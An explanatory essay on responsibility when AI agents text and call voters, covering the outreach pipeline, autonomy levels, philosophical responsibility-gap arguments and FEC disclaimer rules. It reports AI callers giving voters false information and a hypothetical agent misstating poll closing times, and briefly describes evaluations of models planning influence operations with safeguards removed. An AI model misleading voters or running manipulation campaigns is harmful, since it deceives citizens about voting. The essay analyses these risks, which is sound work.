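# Who is responsible when AI agents conduct political outreach

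## How AI agents contact voters, and who stands behind them

Political outreach means contacting voters directly, by phone, by text message or at the door, to win their support or get them to vote. Machines have long been able to play a recording or send a fixed text to a list, but a conversation needed a volunteer or a paid caller. Since 2023, some US campaigns have also used AI agents for these conversations. An AI agent is a system that uses a language model (the kind of software behind ChatGPT or Claude) to pursue a goal over many steps and take actions such as sending messages. In outreach, it texts or calls voters, answers their questions and argues for a candidate.

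Sooner or later such an agent will tell a voter something false or leave out a legally required notice. Gabriel, Keeling, Manzini and colleagues (2025), in *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, write that people need to know who is responsible for agents operating "in the wild". In politics, the responsible party could be the campaign, the company that sold it the service, the company that trained the model, or nobody. Philosophers call the last case a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no human meets the conditions for blame. Who is responsible depends largely on who did which part of the work.

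### From the voter file to the next message

A language model needs other software to become an agent that can contact voters, because on its own it keeps no memory between prompts and cannot start anything. In *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, Lazar and Cuéllar (2025) call this software scaffolding. It includes the parts that feed the model information, the parts that let it act, and extras such as memory, planning and checks on its output. In outreach, the scaffolding gives the model voter records and incoming texts, and connects it to a text messaging service so it can send messages. However good its model is, an agent can do only what its scaffolding allows, so an agent without access to voter records cannot choose its own recipients.

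The records come from the voter file, which begins as a state's official list of registered voters. All states keep names, addresses and dates of birth, and 45 also hold phone numbers, according to USAFacts' *Voter lists* (2026), but they don't release everything they hold. *What Is a Voter File?*, Girardin's guide for candidates, counts eight states that list phone numbers as available and nine that list them as protected. Commercial data firms buy the public lists and add phone numbers from telecom and consumer data, along with scores that predict turnout, party lean and views on issues. One such firm, TargetSmart, advertises more than 265 million records and 155 million cell phone numbers in its *Voter File*. None of these files shows how anyone voted, because the ballot is secret, so the label "undecided voter" is often a statistical guess. Girardin warns that campaigns misread the scores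 more than any other part of the file.

Next, somebody has to choose recipients. Staff traditionally do this by filtering the file, say for registered Republicans who moved in the past six months and voted in the past three cycles. AdExchanger describes a tool from the advertising firm IQM that accepts such a request in plain language and uses Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to turn it into a database query. The tool selects audiences for ads, but selecting people to text is the same kind of task. The AI can also make mistakes that a spreadsheet wouldn't. In one campaign it predicted that older, highly educated people would have strong opinions about data centers, but the people who cared most were those who lived near one. IQM's human advisers caught the mistake.

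Accounts differ on who writes the opening message. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, says in NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that a human writes and sends the first text in almost all cases, and the AI replies once the recipient answers. But in Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, the vendor Convos says that clients supply candidate biographies, policies and event details, and that its agent then sends "starter texts". Both accounts can be true, since a person can write a text that software sends. Who writes the opener matters because one lawyer can check a single human-written message before anybody receives it.

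When a voter texts back, the vendor's software typically sends the model that text along with the earlier conversation, the campaign's instructions and its approved material. It then sends the voter whatever the model returns, and repeats the process with each new reply. CBS News reported in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* that agents of this kind can hold thousands of conversations in a day. Convos's chief executive, Tom Carroll, told NPR that its agent answers within 30 seconds, which leaves little time for a person to read the answer first. A voice call adds speech recognition and a synthetic voice, and leaves even less time for review.

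Vendors often stress that the agent uses only information the campaign gave it. In Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), for example, Carroll said that Convos relies solely on its client's data. This is hard to guarantee if a language model writes the replies, because giving the model approved documents doesn't erase what it learned in its original training. Voters also ask about things that a candidate's platform leaves out, such as polling hours. Swenson's *Congressional candidate's voter outreach tool is latest AI experiment* reports that Ashley, an early AI phone caller, answered questions about its candidate accurately in a test but gave false information once the conversation went off topic.

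Finally, the system logs the exchange and uses it. In June 2026, the messaging company Subtext and the AI firm aKillion launched IONCandidate, a product that adds every exchange to the individual's voter file and creates new target groups based on what people wrote. Convos gives campaigns detailed reports on the most common questions and frustrations, according to Deseret News (2026). A voter who complains about rent in one conversation may therefore get a text about rent later, and if the agent misunderstood her, that error goes into her file too.

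### How much a person still does

Some vendors now sell all of these steps together. Resonate's *Launch Better Campaigns Faster with AI-Powered Voter Intelligence* advertises a single product that finds persuadable audiences, personalizes messages, sends them and keeps adjusting. The advertisement shows what is for sale rather than how campaigns use it, but it raises the question of what work is left for campaign staff.

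Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade agents by the role left to the user, meaning whoever makes the initial request. In outreach the user is the campaign or its vendor, and the voter is part of the world on which the agent acts. Their own running example is an agent that researches an economic question. Carried over to campaign texting, the five levels look roughly like this:

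| Level | Role of the user | In campaign texting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | A staffer picks the list and decides on every text; the agent suggests wording on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Staff and agent split the work, and staff can edit a draft or take over a conversation |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans the outreach and writes the texts, asking staff for feedback along the way |
| 4 | Approver | The agent runs the outreach and stops only when it gets stuck or needs a sign-off |
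| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; staff can read the logs and switch it off |

One product can operate at several levels. A human may write the opening message while the same system answers replies unsupervised. Subtext advertises IONCandidate as "requiring no staff training or manual oversight", but also says it routes sensitive or complex conversations to a human staffer. That is close to level 4, with software determining what counts as sensitive. Feng and colleagues warn that an agent in this arrangement may not reliably recognize which of its actions are consequential. They also worry about people who approve so many requests that they stop reading them.

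Their central claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the model is. Developers can make a very capable agent ask before every action. This matters for blame, because if an outreach agent picks its own recipients and nobody reads its texts, somebody set it up that way or accepted the default. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) still uses the scale to grade agents that organizations build for themselves, and calls for stricter controls at higher levels. But Gabriel and colleagues note that while an agent that asks too little makes serious mistakes, one that asks too much loses the convenience that was the reason for having it.

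Lazar and Cuéllar also distinguish autonomy in a task from autonomy in a role. An agent that answers voters' questions unsupervised has autonomy in a task. An agent that is told only to win over undecided voters, and decides for itself whom to contact and what to tell them, is partway to autonomy in a role.

### Who can see and control what

The developer, the company that trains the underlying model, is furthest from the voter. It shapes the model's general behavior and can set conditions on the model's use. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* forbids customers to automate campaign outreach, decide which voters get which messages, or run public-facing campaign chatbots. It bars individualized campaign messages even if a human reviews each one. Almost the whole pipeline would breach those terms. Anthropic has loosened its rules. Its *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) prohibited political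 campaigning outright, but *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) treats creating campaign content as a legitimate request and forbids deceptive campaigns and misleading information about voting.

Enforcing such terms depends on what the developer can see. Anthropic uses automated classifiers to look for violations, and a team of investigators looks for coordinated abuse. OpenAI also monitors use and can restrict or end a customer's access, according to its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). These methods are better at catching troll farms than honest-looking errors. A friendly text with the wrong poll closing time looks normal unless someone checks it against the county's actual hours. And if a developer publishes its model for anyone to download, a vendor can run it on its own machines, where the developer can't see how it is used.

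The vendor builds the model into an outreach service and sells it to campaigns. It usually sees more than anyone else involved, because the instructions, documents and conversations all pass through its system. It also controls the software around the model, so it could replace every answer about voting hours with a link to the election office. Sometimes two companies share the vendor's role. For IONCandidate, aKillion supplies the AI and Subtext supplies the messaging.

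The deployer is the campaign, party, committee or person that puts the agent to work. It sets the goal, supplies the material, pays, and can stop the agent. How much it sees depends on what it asks for, such as full transcripts or only a summary of voters' concerns. Consultants often work between the deployer and the vendor, and the roles can overlap. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that in the state's 2026 Supreme Court race, a cofounder of the outside group that deployed a Convos agent was also managing partner of a strategy firm. The candidate the group supported was not the deployer, and her spokesperson said that the campaign "can't control the activity of outside groups in this race".

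Phone carriers deliver the messages. They require campaigns to register with a vetting body called The Campaign Registry, according to *Political Text Messaging*, a guide by the texting vendor Call Loop. A carrier can tell which number is sending messages and how many, and it can block them, but it has no particular reason to check what a text claims about an election.

The voter sees less than anyone else involved, only a number, some words and perhaps a name. Campaigns & Elections reported that Convos encourages its clients to disclose the AI in the opening text, which falls short of a requirement. A voter can ask questions, ignore the message or tell the sender to stop. Stefanie Party, who gets up to five political texts a day in Cleveland, told NPR that even when an AI claims to be giving her good information, "I really have no idea who's on the other side".

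### Kinds of responsibility

Responsibility can be causal, moral or legal. Causal responsibility only means having contributed to an outcome. Everyone in the chain has some, including the carrier, and so does a storm that closes a polling place. Moral responsibility means deserving blame or praise. Legal responsibility means that the law attaches a consequence, such as a fine. Someone who did nothing blameworthy can be legally responsible, and someone who did may not be.

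Philosophers since Aristotle have usually required both control and knowledge for moral blame. A person has control if they could have prevented the harm or acted differently. They meet the knowledge condition if they knew what they were doing and what might come of it, or should have known. Without "should have known", anyone could escape blame by taking care not to look. When many people each contribute a little, one may have the control and another the knowledge. This is partly why the problem of many hands, the difficulty of assigning responsibility in such groups, is so hard to solve.

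The law can assign responsibility through criminal, civil or administrative proceedings. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes, must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and can seek prison. In a civil case, an injured party sues, usually for money, and generally needs to show only that its account is more likely true than not. In an administrative case, an agency enforces the rules in its field, often through fines. Vicarious liability can arise in any of these proceedings, most often civil ones. It makes one party answer for what another did on its behalf, even if the first party was not at fault, as when an employer pays for a delivery driver's crash. Traditionally, the doctrine requires a person who committed the wrong, and software is not a person. Calling software an "agent" does not make it one in law, where an agent is someone who has agreed to act for another and under that other's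 control.

Many rules also have a mental element, such as knowledge or intent, that the law requires for someone to have broken them. The usual levels, from highest to lowest, are intent, knowledge, recklessness (seeing a serious risk and going ahead anyway) and negligence (failing to take reasonable care). Strict liability rules require none of these. Where a rule requires knowledge or intent, a prosecutor has to show that a human being or an organization had it.

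### The worked case

In a hypothetical case, a political committee pays a vendor $80,000. The vendor's agent, which runs on another company's model, is instructed to win over undecided voters. It chooses the recipients itself, writes 40,000 different text messages and places 10,000 voice calls. It also gives 600 voters the wrong closing time for the polls, which nobody told it to do.

There is little sign that anyone intended to mislead voters, since the committee wanted votes and gains nothing from a voter who arrives after the polls close. It is less clear whether anyone knew about the wrong times. If the vendor keeps logs, the errors are in them, and the question is whether somebody should have checked. The volume of texts is a weaker excuse for not checking than it seems. Reading 40,000 texts at 15 seconds each would take about 167 hours. At $20 an hour, that would cost about $3,300,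 or 4 percent of what the committee paid. Searching the texts for the word "polls" would take minutes. The calls are different because nobody can review a live conversation in advance.

Gabriel and colleagues suggest, as a starting point, that an AI agent should not do anything that would be illegal for its human user. This rule is sensible, but it doesn't help much with the 600 people who were told the wrong closing time. A volunteer who gives out the wrong time by mistake has usually committed no crime, because laws against false voting information tend to require that the speaker knew it was false. The comparison with a volunteer also leaves out scale, since one volunteer would struggle to mislead 600 people in an afternoon.

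In a variant of the case, a private person with no committee or vendor starts a similar agent at home with the same goal, spends almost nothing and forgets about it, and the agent keeps messaging voters. Current models may be capable of this. In April 2026, Anthropic reported tests of whether its models could plan and run an entire influence operation without human prompting. Its latest models refused nearly every task with safeguards on, but two of them completed more than half when the safeguards were off, though Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction. The tests concerned manipulation, such as the use of fake personas, and a model that refuses such work might well argue openly for a candidate.

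The person in the variant had full control on the first day and knew what the agent was for. Weeks later, they can still switch it off but have forgotten that it is running. There is no contract or invoice, and no vendor is keeping logs.

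## Philosophical arguments over whether anyone is responsible

Nobody in the worked case wanted 600 voters to hear the wrong closing time or chose the words that misled them. Philosophers have argued about harms like this since 2004, mostly in relation to robots and weapons. Some conclude that when a machine is independent enough, no human deserves blame for what it does. Their critics think somebody usually does, but disagree about who and for what.

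### Matthias on the loss of control

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name. He starts with the ordinary way of assigning responsibility for machines. A manual tells the operator what a machine will do, and an operator who then uses it accepts responsibility for the results. If someone burns their house down with a candle, they are to blame. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because candles aren't supposed to do that. Either way, responsibility goes to whoever had control. Matthias argues that this method fails for machines that learn:

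1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently.
2. A learning machine changes its behavior as it works, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in a particular situation.
3. Human supervision cannot make up for this when the machine is too fast, when it has better information than the supervisor, or when supervision costs too much.
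4. For a growing class of machine actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be responsible.
5. Society can't realistically do without such machines, so it has to find some way of dealing with the gap.

One of his examples is an elevator that learns a building's traffic patterns. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator has been adjusting itself since it went into service. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so the mistake isn't a defect in the usual sense either.

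This argument applies only partly to outreach agents. The underlying model usually stays fixed while the agent works, although the agent's notes on each voter change. The agent's exact words are unpredictable because they depend on what voters write and on training that nobody can inspect line by line. But supervision is often practical, and in the worked case only the live calls are beyond review. Space probes and medical diagnosis may need learning machines, but campaigns managed without AI agents until 2023.

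Much of the later debate depends on a claim Matthias makes in a footnote. A manufacturer may know that 97 percent of its elevators run almost perfectly, but Matthias doesn't think such a statistic helps decide who is responsible for a particular failure. Similarly, the committee can't know which voters will get false information, but it can be fairly sure that some will.

### Sparrow's process of elimination

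In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asks who should be put on trial if an autonomous aircraft knowingly bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He rules out the programmers, the commanding officer and the machine.

The programmers are to blame only if they were negligent. If they warned buyers that the system might attack the wrong targets, the buyers accepted that risk. If the system learns from experience, it may make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

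The commanding officer looks like a better candidate, since an officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. But the more an autonomous weapon picks its own targets, as it is supposed to, the less fair it is to blame the officer for its choice.

Sparrow thinks it makes sense to blame a machine only if it makes sense to punish it, and that punishment requires something that can suffer. An army could dock a robot's wages or destroy it, but in his view this would be punishment only if people who later learned that the robot was innocent would feel they had seriously wronged it.

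In "Killer Robots," Robert Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but not mature enough to bear the blame themselves. He concludes that using these weapons is wrong, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death.

Sparrow's argument concerns machines far more independent than any that existed when he wrote. He accepted that the weapons of his time were like artillery, and an outreach agent that tells voters the wrong closing time for the polls is more like a stray shell than a pilot who decides to kill prisoners. His conclusion also depends on what soldiers owe the people they kill. Campaigns owe voters honesty and some care, but it would take a further argument to show that they may send a message only if someone would be to blame for any mistake in it. Newspapers also make honest mistakes,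 and they usually respond by publishing a correction.

### More than one gap

Matthias and Sparrow are mainly concerned with blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that blame is only one of four kinds of responsibility that can be missing. The table applies their four gaps to the worked case.

| Gap | What is missing | In the worked case |
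|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame, because nobody had the necessary intention, knowledge or control | Nobody meant to mislead voters, and perhaps nobody noticed the errors |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions and reasons to others | A voter asks why she got that text, and the staff don't know |
| Public accountability | Public officials who can explain their decisions to the public | A private committee may owe no such explanation, but a sitting official whose campaign used the agent might |
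| Active responsibility | People who know that preventing harm is their job, and who are able and willing to do it | The committee assumes that the vendor checks answers about voting, and the vendor assumes the reverse |

These responsibility gaps need different remedies. Good logs help staff explain what happened, but they don't make anyone more willing to prevent it. The committee can close only the gap in active responsibility before the first text goes out, by deciding who will check what the agent tells people about voting.

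Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, argues that people who suffer harm look for a wrongdoer to punish, and that machines will cause more of the harm as they do more. But machines can't deserve punishment, and their makers often won't either, because deserving it takes intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The desire to punish then has no proper target. Someone who believes in deserved punishment could reply that there is no gap, since no guilty person goes free. Danaher accepts this but worries that the public will find a scapegoat.

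He treats compensation as a separate, easier problem that insurance or new liability rules could solve. This is more convincing for robot injuries than for elections, because money can't restore a voter's lost vote.

### Blame for deploying the agent

Most people would blame a drunk driver for a crash even if he was by then too drunk to steer, because he had control when he chose to drink and drive. Philosophers call this tracing, which means following blame for an uncontrolled outcome back to an earlier choice that the person did control. The committee couldn't control the agent's words, but it chose to let an unpredictable system answer voters' questions unsupervised. That choice was reckless if the committee saw a serious risk of false answers, and probably negligent if it never considered the risk.

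Danaher rejects a reply of this kind. He argues that people don't consider it reckless to create other useful devices that someone might misuse, and that it would be unfair to blame designers for behavior they couldn't reasonably have expected. These are good objections to blaming a developer for everything anyone does with its model. They are much weaker objections to blaming a committee that gives an agent one specific job, when false answers have been a known problem since Ashley, the early AI phone caller.

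Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, defines you as controlling an outcome if you could give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if you gave it and would not occur if you didn't. A commander who sends out an autonomous weapon usually lacks this control over a particular bombing, but does control whether anyone faces the risk of being bombed by that weapon. Similarly, the committee didn't control which voters got a wrong closing time, but no voter would have faced that risk if it hadn't deployed the agent.

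This directly answers Matthias's footnote, since it treats the statistical risk itself as something a person controls. Himmelreich claims only that such control partly explains why a commander is responsible, and he sets aside knowledge, the other condition for blame. He also allows that responsibility may sometimes mean owing an explanation, and perhaps an apology, without deserving blame.

Luck is a problem for tracing. Suppose two committees deploy the same agent with the same lack of care, and one misleads 600 voters while the other misleads nobody. Both took the same risk, so it is hard to see why one should deserve more blame, yet voters have a complaint against only one. Tracing can also fail when the deployer was careful. If the committee had tested the agent, instructed it not to discuss voting hours and spot-checked the texts, and an error had still slipped through, there might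 be no culpable choice to trace it back to.

Simpson and Müller, two philosophers whose work Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, argue that society should tolerate AI accidents for which nobody is to blame, just as it tolerates bridge collapses that happen despite reasonable precautions. Their condition is that the risk is as low as the technology allows and nobody bears an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this assumes we know what reasonable care means for AI, which is unclear. That is true in general, but some cases in political outreach are clear. For example, a vendor that doesn't refer questions about voting hours to the election office can't claim that the risk was as low as the technology allowed.

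### Many hands, groups and volunteers for blame

Another reply to Matthias is that the responsibility gap he describes existed long before machine learning. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe an automated car whose behavior depends on its driver, its manufacturer, two software companies, data from other drivers and several public agencies. After a crash, each of them may have a decent excuse. Large bureaucracies already had this problem of many hands, though opaque software makes it worse. The worked case has the same structure. The vendor had the logs, the committee could have paid for a review, and the developer knew that its model sometimes produces false statements. Each had some way to reduce the errors, but each could assume that someone else was dealing with them.

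If the problem is not new, existing ways of assigning responsibility may help. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke (2013) argues against Sparrow that the military chain of command already distributes responsibility and can settle who answers for autonomous weapons. Campaign outreach has no such chain. The committee has a contract with the vendor, the vendor has another with the developer, and the candidate may have no connection with any of them, as one candidate's spokesperson said in Wisconsin.

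Danaher adds that when blame is spread over a large team, each member's share may be too small to match a serious harm. This treats blame as a fixed amount to be divided, which is doubtful. If two lifeguards both ignore a drowning swimmer, neither is only half to blame. Danaher's point does apply to an engineer who wrote one small part of a messaging system, but it is a weaker defense for a vendor that left out a check it knew how to build.

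Blame may also fall on the organization rather than the people in it. Philip Pettit and Christian List, whom Himmelreich cites on this point, argue that some groups can be responsible in their own right. Roughly, the group must face a choice that matters morally, be able to judge its options, and control which one it takes. An established political party could meet these conditions, since it has procedures for making decisions and can choose who speaks for it. The party could then be responsible for a bad decision even if no single member did much wrong.

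But group blame doesn't fit every deployer. A committee may consist of just a treasurer and a bank account, and may dissolve before anyone complains. Danaher notes that even when an organization lasts, penalizing it often leaves the public unsatisfied. After the 2008 financial crisis, people wanted individual bankers punished as well as banks fined.

People and groups can also accept responsibility for things that weren't their fault. A mother whose son breaks a neighbor's window will normally apologize and pay for it. If she only pointed out that she had been at work, the neighbor could fairly complain about her too. Danaher discusses a formal version for companies that release autonomous robots, in which senior managers would have command responsibility for whatever the robots do. The managers would know the rule before entering the business, so blaming them would be fairer, and they would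 have a reason to add safeguards such as an off switch. Danaher thinks this might close even the retribution gap, though he sees pitfalls.

A committee could announce that it takes responsibility for everything its agent says and will correct any errors. Misled voters would then have someone to turn to, even if no one had been careless. But unless a rule such as vicarious liability makes the committee answerable, it can decline to do this, and in a close race it has a strong incentive to blame the vendor.

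### Whether AI creates a special gap

Some philosophers deny that AI creates a special gap in responsibility. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects both the pessimists who want to restrict AI because of the gap and the optimists who want to bridge it. He argues that moral responsibility is flexible enough to cover new technology. Peter Königs, another skeptic, asks those who believe in the gap to say more precisely when it arises and why it is worrying.

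Himmelreich suggests that a responsibility gap arises if a machine that can act but can't bear moral responsibility does something, nobody is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same thing would have been. One can apply this definition by imagining a volunteer in the agent's place. If she copied the closing time from the county's website and the website was wrong, few people would blame her, so an agent that made the same mistake would leave no gap. If she made up a plausible time and stated it as fact, she would be to blame. Language models often make this second kind of mistake, and they can't bear the blame that she would.

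The skeptics are therefore right that many AI errors are ordinary accidents, but some are not. For those, one has to show that someone else was at fault, perhaps whoever let the agent make things up, and calling responsibility flexible doesn't establish who that was.

Danaher has since argued, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), that some gaps are welcome. When every option involves a serious moral loss, it can be a relief to hand the choice to a machine. That may be a reason to automate some painful decisions in medicine, but it doesn't apply to telling voters when the polls are open, because that question has a right answer and nobody is better off for not having to give it.

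### Blaming the machine

If no human seems blameworthy, one could try to make the agent itself responsible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mention proposals for "electronic personhood", which would give some AI systems a legal status of their own. An agent with that status might hold money or insurance to compensate the people it harmed, but the vendor or the committee would presumably have to supply the money. It would be simpler to make them pay directly.

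Moral blame is harder still to assign to an AI agent. Sparrow's objection about suffering applies to outreach agents as much as to weapons. Danaher adds that a system can be excellent at reaching a goal without having humanlike beliefs or intentions, or any sensitivity to moral reasons. A vendor should delete an agent or change its instructions after an error, but this repairs the system rather than punishing it.

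Danaher also describes a more practical danger. Experiments suggest that people blame robots more readily when the robots look human or don't explain what they are doing. A company could exploit this by building machines that draw the blame its managers deserve. Political campaigns have a similar temptation, because an agent with a name and a friendly voice is easy to blame, and the campaign can announce that it has stopped using it.

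### When the harm is a sentence

Unlike a bomb, a false closing time does harm only if people believe it, and a second message can correct it while the polls are open. People are also responsible in a particular way for what they say. Green and Michel (2022) explain in *What Might Machines Mean?* that anyone who asserts something becomes committed to its truth. If it is false, others can accuse the speaker of error even if she was careful, and if she lied or had no good grounds for it, they can accuse her of something worse. So it matters whether anyone in the worked case asserted the closing times.

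Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, argues that machines can be authors, at least to a degree. Google Maps can produce directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk that perhaps no human has ever considered, and the content comes from the system rather than from any engineer. A machine can even be insincere in a limited sense. If a coffee chain pays for a navigation system that presents slower routes past its shops as the fastest, the directions are false by design.

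Nickel thinks a machine can't vouch for what it says, so he divides authorship in two. The machine supplies the words, and a person or company takes responsibility for them. His model is a father, Bart, who sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to buy flour. She chooses the bag and talks to the shopkeeper, but if anyone asks why she bought that kind, Bart is expected to answer.

Nickel uses the term "proxy speech" for a machine speaking on someone's behalf. He thinks law or convention has to settle whom the machine speaks for, because otherwise a company can use it to avoid its commitments. For example, an airline whose ticketing system failed to apply a price increase might say that the sales didn't reflect its intentions and so don't bind it. Nickel was writing about systems with narrow jobs, such as giving directions, whereas an outreach agent that will discuss almost anything has a much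 broader one.

Green and Michel agree that machines can speak as proxies, but criticize Nickel for saying that machines do so "to a substantial degree", because they think a speaker either asserts something or doesn't. They also set stricter conditions for speaking as a proxy. In one of their examples, an official in Missouri's tax department writes to tell a taxpayer that she owes another $198. The official can assert this for the state because the state's tax rules already commit it to collecting the money. A sufficiently sophisticated machine could do the same, as long as it stayed within the commitments of whoever it spoke for.

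By this standard, a campaign can assert things in sentences that no human has read. If the agent explains the candidate's published housing plan in new words, the campaign has vouched for the content in advance. But the committee had no position on when the polls closed and gave the agent no information about it, so it could say that the sentences with the wrong closing times were never its own. Green and Michel give sufficient conditions for a machine to assert something on another's behalf but don't claim these are the only ones, so their account neither proves nor refutes the committee's claim.

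The excuse is still poor. Someone who puts an assistant behind a desk marked "Information" can't disown the assistant's wrong answers by saying he never told the assistant anything. The committee invited voters in its own name to ask questions, which gave them reason to think it stood behind the answers. If it did, it made a false statement and owes a correction. If it didn't, it gave 600 people a statement that looked reliable but that nobody vouched for. That is also a wrong, and the committee could have foreseen it.

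Proxy speech has other limits in politics. An outside committee can make claims about a candidate, but it can't make promises for her, because she never authorized it to. A candidate's own agent can make promises that conflict. Among 40,000 different texts, one might promise a tenant a cap on rents while another assures a landlord that there will be none. If the agent is the candidate's proxy, she has committed herself to both. Green and Michel also doubt that their account extends to apologies and expressions of sympathy, which are sincere only if the speaker feels something. When an agent texts a struggling tenant that it is sorry to hear about her rent, it may be expressing sympathy that no one feels.

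### Verdicts on the worked case

The main positions lead to different answers in the worked case and in its variant, where a private person starts an agent at home and forgets about it. In the table, the agent in the variant also gives out wrong closing times.

| Position | Who is responsible in the worked case | Who is responsible in the variant |
|---|---|---|
| Matthias | Nobody, at least for errors that no one could have caught | Nobody |
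| Sparrow | The committee, unless the agent is far more independent than a stray shell | The person who started it, with the same exception |
| Tracing | The committee and the vendor, for letting the agent discuss voting unchecked | The person, for starting it with no end date |
| Many hands | The committee, the vendor and the developer, each for its own failings | Mostly the person, since hardly anyone else was involved |
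| Group responsibility | The committee as a body, if it is organized enough | No group exists |
| Proxy speech | The committee, if it stood behind the agent's answers | The person, if the agent spoke for them |

Most of these positions imply that the committee is responsible, but small changes in the facts can change which of them do. If the committee had taken every reasonable precaution, it would not be responsible under tracing, but on the proxy view it might still have made a false statement and owe voters a correction. If the vendor had warned the committee in writing that the agent sometimes gets voting hours wrong, then by Sparrow's reasoning about programmers, the committee accepted that risk when it went ahead. A vendor that had promised its agent would use only the committee's own material would find it harder to shift the blame to the committee.

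The variant seems simpler because it involves only one person. That person had control in Himmelreich's sense, since no voter would have faced the risk if they hadn't started the agent. But they later forgot about it, and because people don't choose to forget, whether they are to blame for a message sent in the sixth week depends on what they could have foreseen on the first day. They could probably have foreseen forgetting the agent, since people often lose interest in projects, and setting an end date or a spending limit takes a minute. Similarly, someone who leaves the stove on when they go on vacation is to blame for the resulting fire, even if they forgot the stove was on.

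Forgetting to set an end date is still a small fault compared with the harm that thousands of messages can do, so the mismatch Danaher describes between blame and harm can arise even without a large team. Most of these positions hold the person responsible, but that is little help to the voters, who cannot find out who that person is. The person also doesn't know that there is anything to answer for.

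## Campaign finance disclosure law

Voters who hear from a forgotten agent cannot tell who started it. Campaign finance law is supposed to prevent this anonymity in federal elections (races for president, the Senate and the House) by requiring a notice on many political messages and public reports of the money behind them. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which has six seats, interprets these rules and enforces them in civil cases.

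### Who has to sign

The notice, called a disclaimer, states who paid for a message and whether a candidate authorized it. Federal law (52 U.S.C. 30120 and 11 CFR 110.11) sets out three versions, and the FEC's *Advertising and disclaimers* gives sample wording for each. A candidate's own committee can write "Paid for by the Sam Jones for Congress Committee." An outside group that pays for a message with the candidate's approval names itself and adds that the candidate authorized it. Without that approval, the group must give its full name, along with a street address, phone number or website, and state that no candidate authorized the message.

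Campaign finance disclaimers don't name who wrote a message. Campaigns have long used speechwriters and ad agencies, and the law attributes their words to whoever pays for them. It treats an AI agent's words the same way. *Scope and Definitions*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), defines a "person" to include only individuals and organizations, so software can't be the payer. Nickel thought that law or convention had to settle whom a machine speaks for. Disclaimer law does this for one narrow purpose, making the payer responsible for the notice but not for the truth of the message.

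A committee that hires a vendor is still responsible for disclaimers. Before the 2004 election, David Vitter's Senate committee hired a company that made about 490,000 calls without clearly stating who had paid for them. The FEC held the committee responsible for the missing disclaimers. A committee breaks the rule whether it omits the notice by accident or on purpose.

Disclaimer rules are stricter for political committees, which are roughly groups that raise or spend more than $1,000 a year and exist mainly to influence federal elections. Anyone else needs a disclaimer only on messages that expressly urge people to elect or defeat a candidate, or that ask for contributions.

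| Type of message | From a political committee | From anyone else, if it urges a vote or asks for money |
|---|---|---|
| Phone calls | Disclaimer if more than 500 are substantially similar within 30 days | Same threshold |
| Letters and postcards | Same threshold as calls | Same threshold |
| Emails | Disclaimer if more than 500 are substantially similar | No disclaimer |
| Paid internet ads | Disclaimer | Disclaimer |
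| Unpaid posts on social media | No disclaimer | No disclaimer |
| Text messages | Unsettled | Unsettled |

### Five hundred similar calls

A "telephone bank" means more than 500 calls "of an identical or substantially similar nature" within 30 days. The committee in the worked case can't stay under this threshold by spacing out its calls, because 10,000 calls would take 20 months at 500 every 30 days. Whether it needs disclaimers therefore depends on how similar the calls are.

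Under FEC regulations, messages are substantially similar if they share "substantially the same template or language" and differ only in non-material ways, such as the recipient's name, occupation or location. The FEC adopted this definition in 2002 to catch senders who changed one sentence every 490 letters, or who added a paragraph for a targeted group to an otherwise identical letter. In 2004 it applied the definition to a brochure whose versions varied with each precinct's ballot.

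In all these examples, somebody edited a single text, whereas an AI agent can write each message from scratch. The closest precedent involves handwritten postcards. Postcards to Voters is a group whose volunteers write to Democratic voters before elections, and a bot called Abby gives them the addresses. According to the FEC's *First General Counsel's Report* on the case, the organizers wanted each card to include the candidate's name and party, the office, the election date and one required sentence. Volunteers wrote the rest in their own words from talking points, and the organizers told them not to make things up. The group said that 6,376 volunteers sent 347,709 cards in 2017 for Doug Jones, a Senate candidate in Alabama.

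A complaint alleged that the postcards needed disclaimers. The FEC (2022) dismissed it, noting that the volunteers had discretion over wording and design and that there was no evidence that more than 500 cards used the same template.

This would closely describe an outreach agent if a language model replaced the volunteers, and a committee's lawyer would build an argument on it. The definition concerns the language of the messages, not the agent's instructions, which voters never see. The differences between calls are also material. A tenant may hear about rent and a landlord about property taxes, and the reason to vote for someone is surely a material part of a call that asks for a vote.

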